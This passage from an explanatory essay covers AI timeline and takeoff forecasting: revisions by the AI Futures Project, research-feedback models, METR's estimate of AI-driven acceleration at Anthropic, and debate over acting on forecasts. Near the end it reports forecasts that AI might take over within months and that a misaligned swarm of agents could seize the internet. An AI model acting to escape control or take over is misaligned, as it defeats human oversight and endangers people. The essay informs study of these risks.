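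*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the earlier dates in April. METR's new tasks had made the trend steeper, and new models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one. At a constant four months per doubling, the lower horizon alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

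In August the group said its dates had changed little, moving slightly earlier. Its main new method avoided choosing a required horizon by using *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2 and assumed that the excess over 1 doubled every five months. He thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, so the excess has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. A third method used the companies' revenue.

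All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more encouraging if the inputs were better known and different people had chosen them. A trial by METR had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Employees at Anthropic, by contrast, had reported an average of 4. Lifland was also still very uncertain, and his 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

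The November revision was much larger. After METR estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic considerably, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a *Superhuman AI Researcher* would probably arrive in 2027. At this milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most optimistic about AI progress, had expected it around the end of 2028. Lifland now expected the Superhuman AI Researcher about two years before the date he had given in August for the Automated Coder, which should be easier to achieve.

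The forecast assumes that companies and governments don't deliberately slow AI development. If they do, and 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the group could reasonably say that this condition was not met.

### Checking revisions before the outcome is known

Even before any of these dates arrive, one can check whether a forecaster's revisions make sense. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance and is waiting for a test result. There is a 25% chance of a good result, which would raise the forecast to 60%, and a 75% chance of a poor one, which would lower it to 20%. The average is

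0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%

If the average were 40%, the forecaster would already have reason to say 40%. The direction of the next revision can still be predictable. In this example, the forecast falls three times out of four, but a rise is three times as large as a fall, so the expected change is zero.

It also follows that a forecaster shouldn't change their mind too much. If they start at probability *p*, the squares of all their later revisions, including the final one to 0 or 1 when the outcome is known, should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. A much larger total suggests that the forecaster overreacts to news, and a much smaller one suggests that they react too little or start out too confident.

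The first rule need not hold for median dates, because a median is not an average. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that current methods will lead to AGI in 2030 and a 40% chance that it will take until 2060. The median is 2030. If next year's research settles the question, the median will either stay at 2030 or jump to 2060, and the probability-weighted average of those outcomes is 2042. The forecaster should therefore expect the median to move 12 years later, even without having made a mistake. If the two chances were reversed, the median would start at 2060 and move 12 years earlier on average.

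Median forecasts also move later as years pass without AGI. If AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the median is always about 13.5 years away, so it moves a year later with every year that passes without AGI. The probability of AGI by a fixed date doesn't change on average. For a date 14 years away, it is 51.2%. After a year without AGI it falls to 48.7%, but there is a 5% chance that AGI arrives during that year and raises it to 100%, so its expected value stays at 51.2%.

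It is therefore better to test the AI Futures Project's probabilities than its medians. Under Lifland's inputs, the original model gave a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and the corrected one gave 30%. His August 2026 dates imply roughly an 18% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027. In November he thought a harder milestone likely in 2027, so his probability must have been at least 50%. Starting from 55%, the squares of all the changes should add up to 0.25 on average. The squares of these three add up to about 0.18, and from 50% the remaining changes should add another 0.25 on average, for a total of about 0.43.

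This is weak evidence that the forecasts have moved around too much. It comes from a single series of forecasts, the milestones are not identical, and the first two figures came from a model rather than Lifland's overall judgement. Large revisions are also justified after large surprises. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's findings implied for November.

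The direction of the revisions is less suspicious. The dates moved later during 2025, then earlier three times in 2026. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would move in the same direction a quarter of the time.

### Metaculus and individual forecasters

Metaculus has asked about AGI since 2020, in two main versions. The weaker version requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test, answer at least 90% of a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns, do well on the math section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The stronger version requires a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, high scores on MMLU's exams and on a set of programming problems, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions. People who cite Metaculus's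 date for "AGI" usually mean the date for the stronger version.

In 2020 the median for that version was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. By December 2024 it had fallen to 2031, and by February 2026 it had risen to 2033. Most of that two-year rise reflects the 14 months that had passed, since AGI was still forecast to be about seven years away.

The earlier fall of almost 40 years is harder to judge. It could be a reasonable response to a few surprises such as ChatGPT, because a sceptic's median can drop by decades when a possibility they thought less likely starts to look true. If it came in many small steps in the same direction, it would suggest that forecasters repeatedly underreacted. The crowd also changed, and a pooled date can fall because newcomers give earlier dates, even if nobody changes their mind.

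Individual forecasters' records avoid that problem. In 2023 and 2024, most well-known forecasters who have published at least two dates for roughly the same kind of AGI moved their dates earlier, although Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, was an exception. During 2025, most of those who changed their dates moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Jurkovic and Dario Amodei. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. These comparisons are rough because forecasters define AGI differently, and some changed their definition between forecasts.

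So many people revised their dates together because they were all reacting to the same new models, which isn't a sign of error. The test for error is whether an observer could have used one round of revisions to predict the next. Someone who noticed the trend towards earlier dates at the end of 2024 and moved their own forecast earlier still would have gone in the opposite direction from the 2025 revisions, but doing the same in April 2026 would have anticipated the AI Futures Project's November revision.

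## Forecasting the speed of takeoff

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates so much in November 2026 because AI seemed to be speeding up its own development. The main question in forecasting takeoff is how strong that effect will become, and for years people argued about it with almost no data.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known dispute is between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated takeoff at length in late 2021. Both thought AI would transform the world, but they disagreed about how much warning people would get.

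Christiano argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something, so someone will probably build AI that can do much of the world's research before anyone builds AI that can do all of it. Companies will use the earlier systems, and the economy should be growing very fast by the time superintelligence arrives. His test of a slow takeoff is therefore whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. At its recent growth of about 3% a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of around 19% a year, so the takeoff he expected would include several years of growth at about that rate before anything more extreme.

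Yudkowsky expected no such warning. He compared AI to Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor. As long as each fission caused fewer than one further fission on average, the reaction died out, but once the average reached 1.0006, the reaction rate doubled every two minutes. He also pointed out that the human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and similar in design, yet only humans have been to the Moon. A modest improvement in AI might likewise bring an enormous gain in ability. He thought regulation and slow-moving industries would keep AI from raising economic output much until it was powerful enough to bypass them.

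Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies aim directly at useful abilities and are unlikely to leave such a large gain unexploited. This is reasonable, but it depends on developers knowing how to find such gains.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, because their views implied similar things for the next few years. They eventually recorded different odds on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold.

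This outcome favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, so someone who had thought Christiano twice as likely to be right should now consider them equally likely to be right. If AI had failed, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano had also given AI a 4% chance of solving the contest's hardest problem, and neither system solved that year's hardest, the sixth.

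The result is even weaker evidence about takeoff itself. A Google DeepMind system had scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold, and the 2025 systems scored 35. That is fast progress, but not a sudden jump. Christiano, who expected gradual progress, seems to have badly underestimated its pace. The experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made the same mistake when they gave AI an 8.6% chance of gold.

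### The feedback loop in symbols

Economists who study research have a simple model that makes the dispute more precise. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much a given amount of computing power can achieve with it, and let *E* be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *E*^*a* / *S*^*b*

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. If *a* is 0.5, doubling the effort makes software improve 41% faster. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the rate of improvement that the same effort can achieve.

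As long as people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *S*. The growth rate of *S* is then proportional to *S*^(*a* − *b*), and each doubling of *S* takes 2^(*b* − *a*) times as long as the last. The doublings get shorter if *a* is greater than *b*, but if *a* is smaller they get longer, even though AI does all the research.

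The table shows how long it takes software to double ten times, which makes it about a thousand times better.

| *a* − *b* | Ten doublings, compared with the first | If the first takes four months | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 5.8 times as long | 1.9 years | 1.1 months |
| 0 | 10 times as long | 3.3 years | 4 months |
| −0.2 | 20 times as long | 6.7 years | 14 months |

In the first row, software improves a thousandfold in under two years and is still accelerating. Its quality would become infinite soon afterwards, so some physical limit would have to stop the growth. In the last row, the same improvement takes almost seven years and progress is slowing down. Nobody can observe the exponents directly, but a difference of 0.4 between them is enough to separate something like Yudkowsky's takeoff from something slower than Christiano's.

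### Estimating the exponents

Researchers usually estimate the ratio *a*/*b*, and the loop accelerates if it exceeds 1. If software has been improving at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just made up for the harder ideas. In that case,

*a*/*b* = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

The ratio depends heavily on what counts as effort. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI measured. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on METR's findings about Anthropic guesses that the number of researchers working on AI capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year. If researchers are the only input, the ratio is between 1.6 (log 3 / log 2) and 2.7 (log 3 / log 1.5), which implies an accelerating takeoff. But if the input that matters is computing power for experiments, and this grows fourfold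 a year, the ratio is 0.8 (log 3 / log 4), which implies a slowing takeoff.

Published estimates also fall on both sides of 1. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), while estimates for image recognition are nearer 1.4. Language models have no comparably long record. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden settled on 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). If *b* is 1 and the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings would take about five months at the top of that range and 41 years at the bottom.

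Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations across this range, also varying the initial boost from AI and how far software could improve before reaching a limit. They gave about a 60% chance that AI would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years into one. These probabilities are only as reliable as the distribution for the ratio, which they had to choose partly by judgement.

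### Whether computing power limits the speed-up

The simple model assumes that extra AI researchers are as useful as the first ones. Erdil and others object that researchers need chips to run experiments, and better software doesn't produce chips. If a company has a million AI researchers and the same data centre as before, most of them will be waiting for results.

Suppose effort depends equally on labour and computing power, so that *E* = √(labour × computing power). If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the AI labour raises effort by only 41%, which halves the exponent *a*. If *a* was 1.2 and *b* is 1, *a* − *b* falls from +0.2 to −0.4. The first ten doublings together then take 47 times as long as the first one, rather than six times as long.

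Davidson replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them. He adds that researchers can test many ideas on small models, and that better researchers choose more informative experiments. If the compute needed for a useful experiment fell as fast as software improved, the bottleneck would disappear and the difference would return to +0.2. This seems right for ideas that work equally well at any model size, but less convincing for ideas that researchers have to test on the largest models, because those models keep growing.

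Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014–2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. In their basic model, labour could replace it easily. When they assumed that experiments must keep pace with the size of the leading models, labour could not replace it at all. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to choose between these assumptions.

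Training also takes time. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its model so that a software improvement doesn't help AI researchers until a company has trained a new system with it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the change made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's earlier and more detailed model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), includes chips and spending as well as software. It extends Cotra's approach by estimating how much effective compute it takes to train AI that can do a given share of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. In the model, takeoff begins when AI could readily do 20% of these tasks and ends when it could do all of them.

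In each simulated year, companies spend money on chips and on research into better hardware and software. This raises the effective compute available for training, so AI can do more tasks, including more of the research itself. Investors also spend more because AI has become more profitable. AI therefore speeds up progress well before it can replace researchers, as Christiano pictured.

The result depends mostly on the gap between the two training requirements. Davidson's central guess was that full automation needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. John Crox later used growth of 10.7 times a year for this model. At that rate, closing the gap would take 3.9 years with no further help from AI, or about two years if AI doubled the average speed of progress. If the gap were only a factor of ten, as Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees might suggest, closing it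 would take less than a year even without any acceleration.

Davidson gave a 25% chance that takeoff in this sense would last less than one year, a 50% chance of less than three years, and an 80% chance of less than ten. He thought superintelligence would probably follow within a year of full automation. But nobody has measured the gap, and it is hard even to tell when AI has reached 20%, because the tasks are weighted by their value in today's economy.

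### Asking forecasters

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot study that asked forecasters directly about acceleration. Eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

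The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought the growth of physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much. They expected any speed-up to come mainly from improvements made after a model's initial training, such as the methods behind reasoning models.

The forecasters then answered again, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median hardly moved, at 20.5%. METR concluded that seeing AI do such projects would resolve most of the disagreement. This is true of the medians, but the experts' answers are puzzling. Either they already expected such AI, or they thought something else, such as computing power, would be the bottleneck. When asked to assume that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the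 experts did consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy consumption in one year and a disaster on the scale of Covid. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would quickly transform the physical economy, while superforecasters expected technical obstacles and human intervention to impede this. With so few participants, replacing a couple of them could have changed any of these medians, but the disagreement about energy is too large for the choice of participants alone to explain.

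The fourth round of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's larger panel, was held in November and December 2025 and focused on the idea that AI might cause an explosion of progress by improving itself. Its questions covered the inputs and side effects of a takeoff rather than its speed. The institute reports that the median expert expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, or about 17% a year. The median expert also expected leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by then, only 40% more than in late 2025, and gave a 5% chance that three companies with no more than five employees would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2027, rising to 50% by the end of 2032.

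These forecasts are for fast growth, but not for AI to replace most of the people at AI companies before 2030. They may prove as cautious as the panel's forecast for hard programming problems, which GPT-5.2 matched five years early. One reader of the institute's post argued that GPT-5.2's gain in ability was smaller than the scores suggested. It solved 5 of 15 problems and the top four earlier models had solved only one each, but those four had solved three different problems between them.

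### METR's estimate for Anthropic

None of these forecasters could see how much AI was speeding up research inside a leading company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team investigated this using Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews with its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the results.

METR's central estimate is a doubling of the pace between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, the company's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

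Three unreleased models contributed to this figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Their inclusion matters because an earlier estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to the old trend.

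METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which could have been another explanation. Staff described large benefits from AI, and in informal polls users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive.

METR was right to treat the polls as very weak evidence. If research effort had risen twelvefold and progress had only doubled, *a* would be about 0.28 in the model above, since 12^0.28 is about 2. Research labour would then have such low returns that even fully automated research might not accelerate for long. The staff more likely overestimated the increase. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned an earlier estimate of a fourfold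 increase in productivity. Taken literally, that estimate meant AI was as useful as having every technical employee think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast, which the post described as very unlikely.

### How much the estimate can bear

METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration was as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reasonable alternative methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the 1.4 figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

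Other errors could go in either direction. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) mentions METR's warnings that easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks.

Dprkay redrew METR's public graph to test other fits. A jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fit the points about as well as a doubled growth rate. The distinction matters for takeoff because a jump need not happen again. Dprkay guessed that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and had only recently become twice as fast.

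Outside evidence is mixed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI published richer data later in November and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily, some at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars a day. If AI were the main reason for Anthropic's acceleration, we would expect OpenAI to have accelerated more too. Naam argues that Anthropic's public models improved quickly partly because the company was catching up with its rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, since a company can also increase its inputs by hiring more people and running more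 experiments.

Readers can't check METR's judgement because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster.

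This is a plausible reason, but it leaves the public relying on a team whose members disagreed, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. One member was offered a job by Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

The redactions matter most for forecasting what happens next. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would seriously hold back progress over the following 12 months. If that is right, it weakens the objection that chips will limit the speed-up. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and said it was not confident in its conclusion. Dprkay suggests that the cost of AI labour could also limit the speed-up. Heavy users' spending at OpenAI doubled in about five weeks during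 the summer, and it can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable.

Even a perfectly measured doubling of progress would not show whether *a* is greater than *b*. If AI assistance quadruples research effort and *a* is 0.5, progress doubles at once, whatever the value of *b*. Later progress depends on whether effort then grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. People at Anthropic still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, so the loop in the model, where AI supplies all the effort, has not yet closed.

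It is also unclear how the estimate bears on the question in METR's pilot. Epoch AI's index had already sped up from about 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024, so METR's comparison period was fast by earlier standards. Anthropic's recent pace, about 29 points a year on dprkay's reading of the graph, is 3.6 times the older rate. If progress across all developers is 1.4 times as fast as in the comparison period, it is about 21 points a year, or 2.6 times the older rate. The pilot asked about a threefold speedup sustained for two years, measured in effective compute rather than index points. Superforecasters had given that outcome an 8% chance. On this rough comparison, the current pace is now close to the threshold, and whether it would be sufficient depends on which data are used.

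### What the forecasters changed

The AI Futures Project inferred from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly the result of crediting AI with 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. Lifland and colleagues report that in August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Based on the new figure, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August the group had still judged reality to be behind it.

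Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast can require a much larger increase in research effort. Suppose half of all progress comes from growth in training compute, which AI has not accelerated. The other half must then go 2.4 times as fast, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7. If *a* is 0.5, that takes almost six times as much research effort.

The group responded by trying several new ways to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

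| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's *research taste*, its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's benefit to research per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
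| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year only if better software alone can sustain an accelerating takeoff, which is the point in dispute. The productivity method uses the self-reports that METR considered very weak.

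The last method kept only the simulated histories in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, so it relied on combinations of assumptions that the group had thought very unlikely three months earlier. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because AI's contribution would then have been growing more slowly than in most of the selected histories. Lifland and colleagues considered possible reasons their model had been wrong, such as poor parameter values and structural flaws. They reached no firm conclusion, and changed their forecasts before repairing the model.

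Whether such a large revision was justified depends on how much one trusts METR. Suppose a forecaster had given a speed-up of at least 1.7 a 4% chance, and thinks METR would report a figure this high 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were not. After the report, the chance should be

0.04 × 0.6 / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

If METR would make such an error only 1% of the time, the answer is 71%. The redacted evidence would help most in choosing between these error rates. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the bottom of METR's range, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.24 times, and nobody would have needed to change their forecast much.

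Others drew different conclusions from METR's report. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He had made most of his revision before it came out, and thought that anyone who needed the report to change their mind had ignored what the companies were already saying. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but according to Mother Jones she also agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

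METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was more restrained. METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Christiano's change was the most striking. In November 2026 he predicted very rapid progress and said AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. He could still be right that abilities improve gradually, since METR measured a steeper slope and not a sudden leap. But the world economy is nowhere near growing at 19% a year, the rate at which output doubles in four years. If AI did take over that soon, there would be no time for the four-year doubling that Christiano expected in 2018 as a warning.

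## Whether to act on these forecasts

Forecasters who had read the same METR report in November 2026 still disagreed about whether AI would take over AI research in 2027, and companies and governments had to make decisions anyway. One option is to leave the probabilities out of those decisions. Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor, make the best-known argument for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Their argument concerns the chance that AI causes human extinction, but parts of it also apply to timelines and takeoff.

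### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Governments must be able to justify costly policies to the public, so a probability that guides such a policy needs a justification too.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability with data on similar past events, with a reliable theory, or with a record of accurate forecasts on similar questions.
3. Forecasters of extinction from AI have none of these.
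4. Their probabilities should therefore not guide policy.

Most of the essay defends the third step. An insurer can estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the estimate by 20%. Forecasters have compared extinction from AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons helps to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

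A good theory can make up for missing data, as it does for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact must be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory for AI. They consider estimates based on the brain's computation far more tenuous, and such estimates don't address loss of control.

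That leaves the forecaster's record, but someone who is good at predicting elections has not shown any skill at predicting an alien landing. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is just as unlike the questions forecasters have practised on. They add that overestimating rare events barely worsens a forecaster's score. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If they answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion questions before the Brier score reliably showed who was better.

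The trillion is misleading, because a sensible test would give both people the same questions and ask only about rare events. Let *ε* be the 1% floor. On events with true probabilities below *ε*, the scores differ by *ε*²/3 on average, with a variance of about *ε*³/3. For 95% confidence, the number of questions needed is about

1.645² × (*ε*³/3) / (*ε*²/3)² ≈ 8.1/*ε* ≈ 810

A large tournament could include that many questions, which mostly answers the objection about scoring. But the questions would have to be about events such as floods and coups, and skill at forecasting those might not extend to AI, so the objection that AI is too unlike other subjects remains.

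### What carries over to timelines and takeoff

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for AI milestones. They accept that someone who has predicted milestones well will probably continue to do so, and many forecasting questions about milestones have resolved since they wrote. Timeline forecasters therefore have a relevant record. It includes some large errors, such as the forecasts for mathematics, but people can learn from them.

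The problem with rare events hardly affects timelines either, because most of the disputed probabilities are not tiny. If a type of event happens half the time, about 17 independent questions are enough to show that a forecaster who says 50% is better than one who says 10%. In practice it would take more questions, because AI milestones tend to arrive together, so they aren't independent.

It is harder to draw conclusions about AGI from forecasts of milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, which the site's users gave a 96% chance. The question was about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but doubted that exam scores could show even whether AI would replace workers. A forecaster's good record on benchmarks may also be weak evidence of good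 judgement about the risks, since short-range accuracy in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was almost uncorrelated with long-range risk estimates.

The argument against acting on these forecasts applies more to takeoff speeds than to timelines. There has been no earlier takeoff to learn from, nobody has a record of predicting one, and published estimates disagree about whether progress would speed up or slow down once AI does all the research.

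Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to using extinction probabilities to justify restrictions on AI development. They don't object to companies using forecasts, and they set a lower standard of public justification for measures such as preparing for economic disruption.

### Deciding without a number

A government that ignores the probabilities still has to accept or reject each proposal. If an official rejects a $1 billion measure as too expensive when it would prevent a $10 billion loss, the official is acting as though the chance of the loss were below 10%, even if they refuse to name a probability.

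Aryeh Englander made a similar point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. If nobody can estimate the risk, he argued, the two can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the essay that people who want to limit others' freedom have the burden of proof. That principle is reasonable for coercive laws but less helpful for deciding how much public money to spend on testing AI systems.

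*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities also let people see who predicts AI progress accurately. This is an advantage over unstated ones, at least for questions that resolve. It doesn't make any particular forecast reliable, but an official could reasonably distrust every published number and still have to judge whether the chance is above or below 10%.

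### When forecasts change the outcome

Another reader of the essay pointed out that when someone gives a probability of disaster from AI, it is unclear how they assume people will respond to the risk. For an asteroid, one can estimate the chance of impact if nobody tries to divert it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so they can sell them. People's response may also depend on the forecast itself, an effect known as reflexivity.

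Moore's law is a well-known example of a forecast that influenced its own outcome. Sarma and colleagues describe how the semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for its technology roadmaps, so that companies, investors and governments planned around the same rate of progress. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't match the predicted pace. Optimistic AI forecasts could similarly speed up progress by attracting money and talent, but they could also slow it by making governments more cautious.

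US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). When its lead author pushed back his dates in 2025, a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, complained publicly, and Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, wrote that the country had built its entire AI policy around an unsound idea. That probably exaggerates the influence of one scenario. But a year later the same forecasters again considered 2027 likely for fully automated AI research, so a government that had changed its policy with each revision would have reversed itself twice. By July 2026 the AI Futures Project was also campaigning to delay superintelligence until 2040. If the campaign succeeds, the group's forecasts will look wrong partly because people believed them.

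People inside the AI companies also called for slowing down. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking for ways to pace AI development. Anthropic endorsed the letter, citing its own research on AI that improves itself (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower progress, partly because of a forecast that a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

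StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The estimated delay is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its other research.

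The group expected more from making companies wait before they use a new model for AI research. In its model, a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks if it applied throughout takeoff. A 60-to-90-day wait, which Amodei wants lawmakers to consider, would delay it by about two months. These figures are rough, since METR's findings had just surprised the same group.

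Nobody outside Anthropic can check how much the delay changed because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, outsiders never saw the original start date. But Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing. The post argues that something did change, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk.

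### Conditional forecasts

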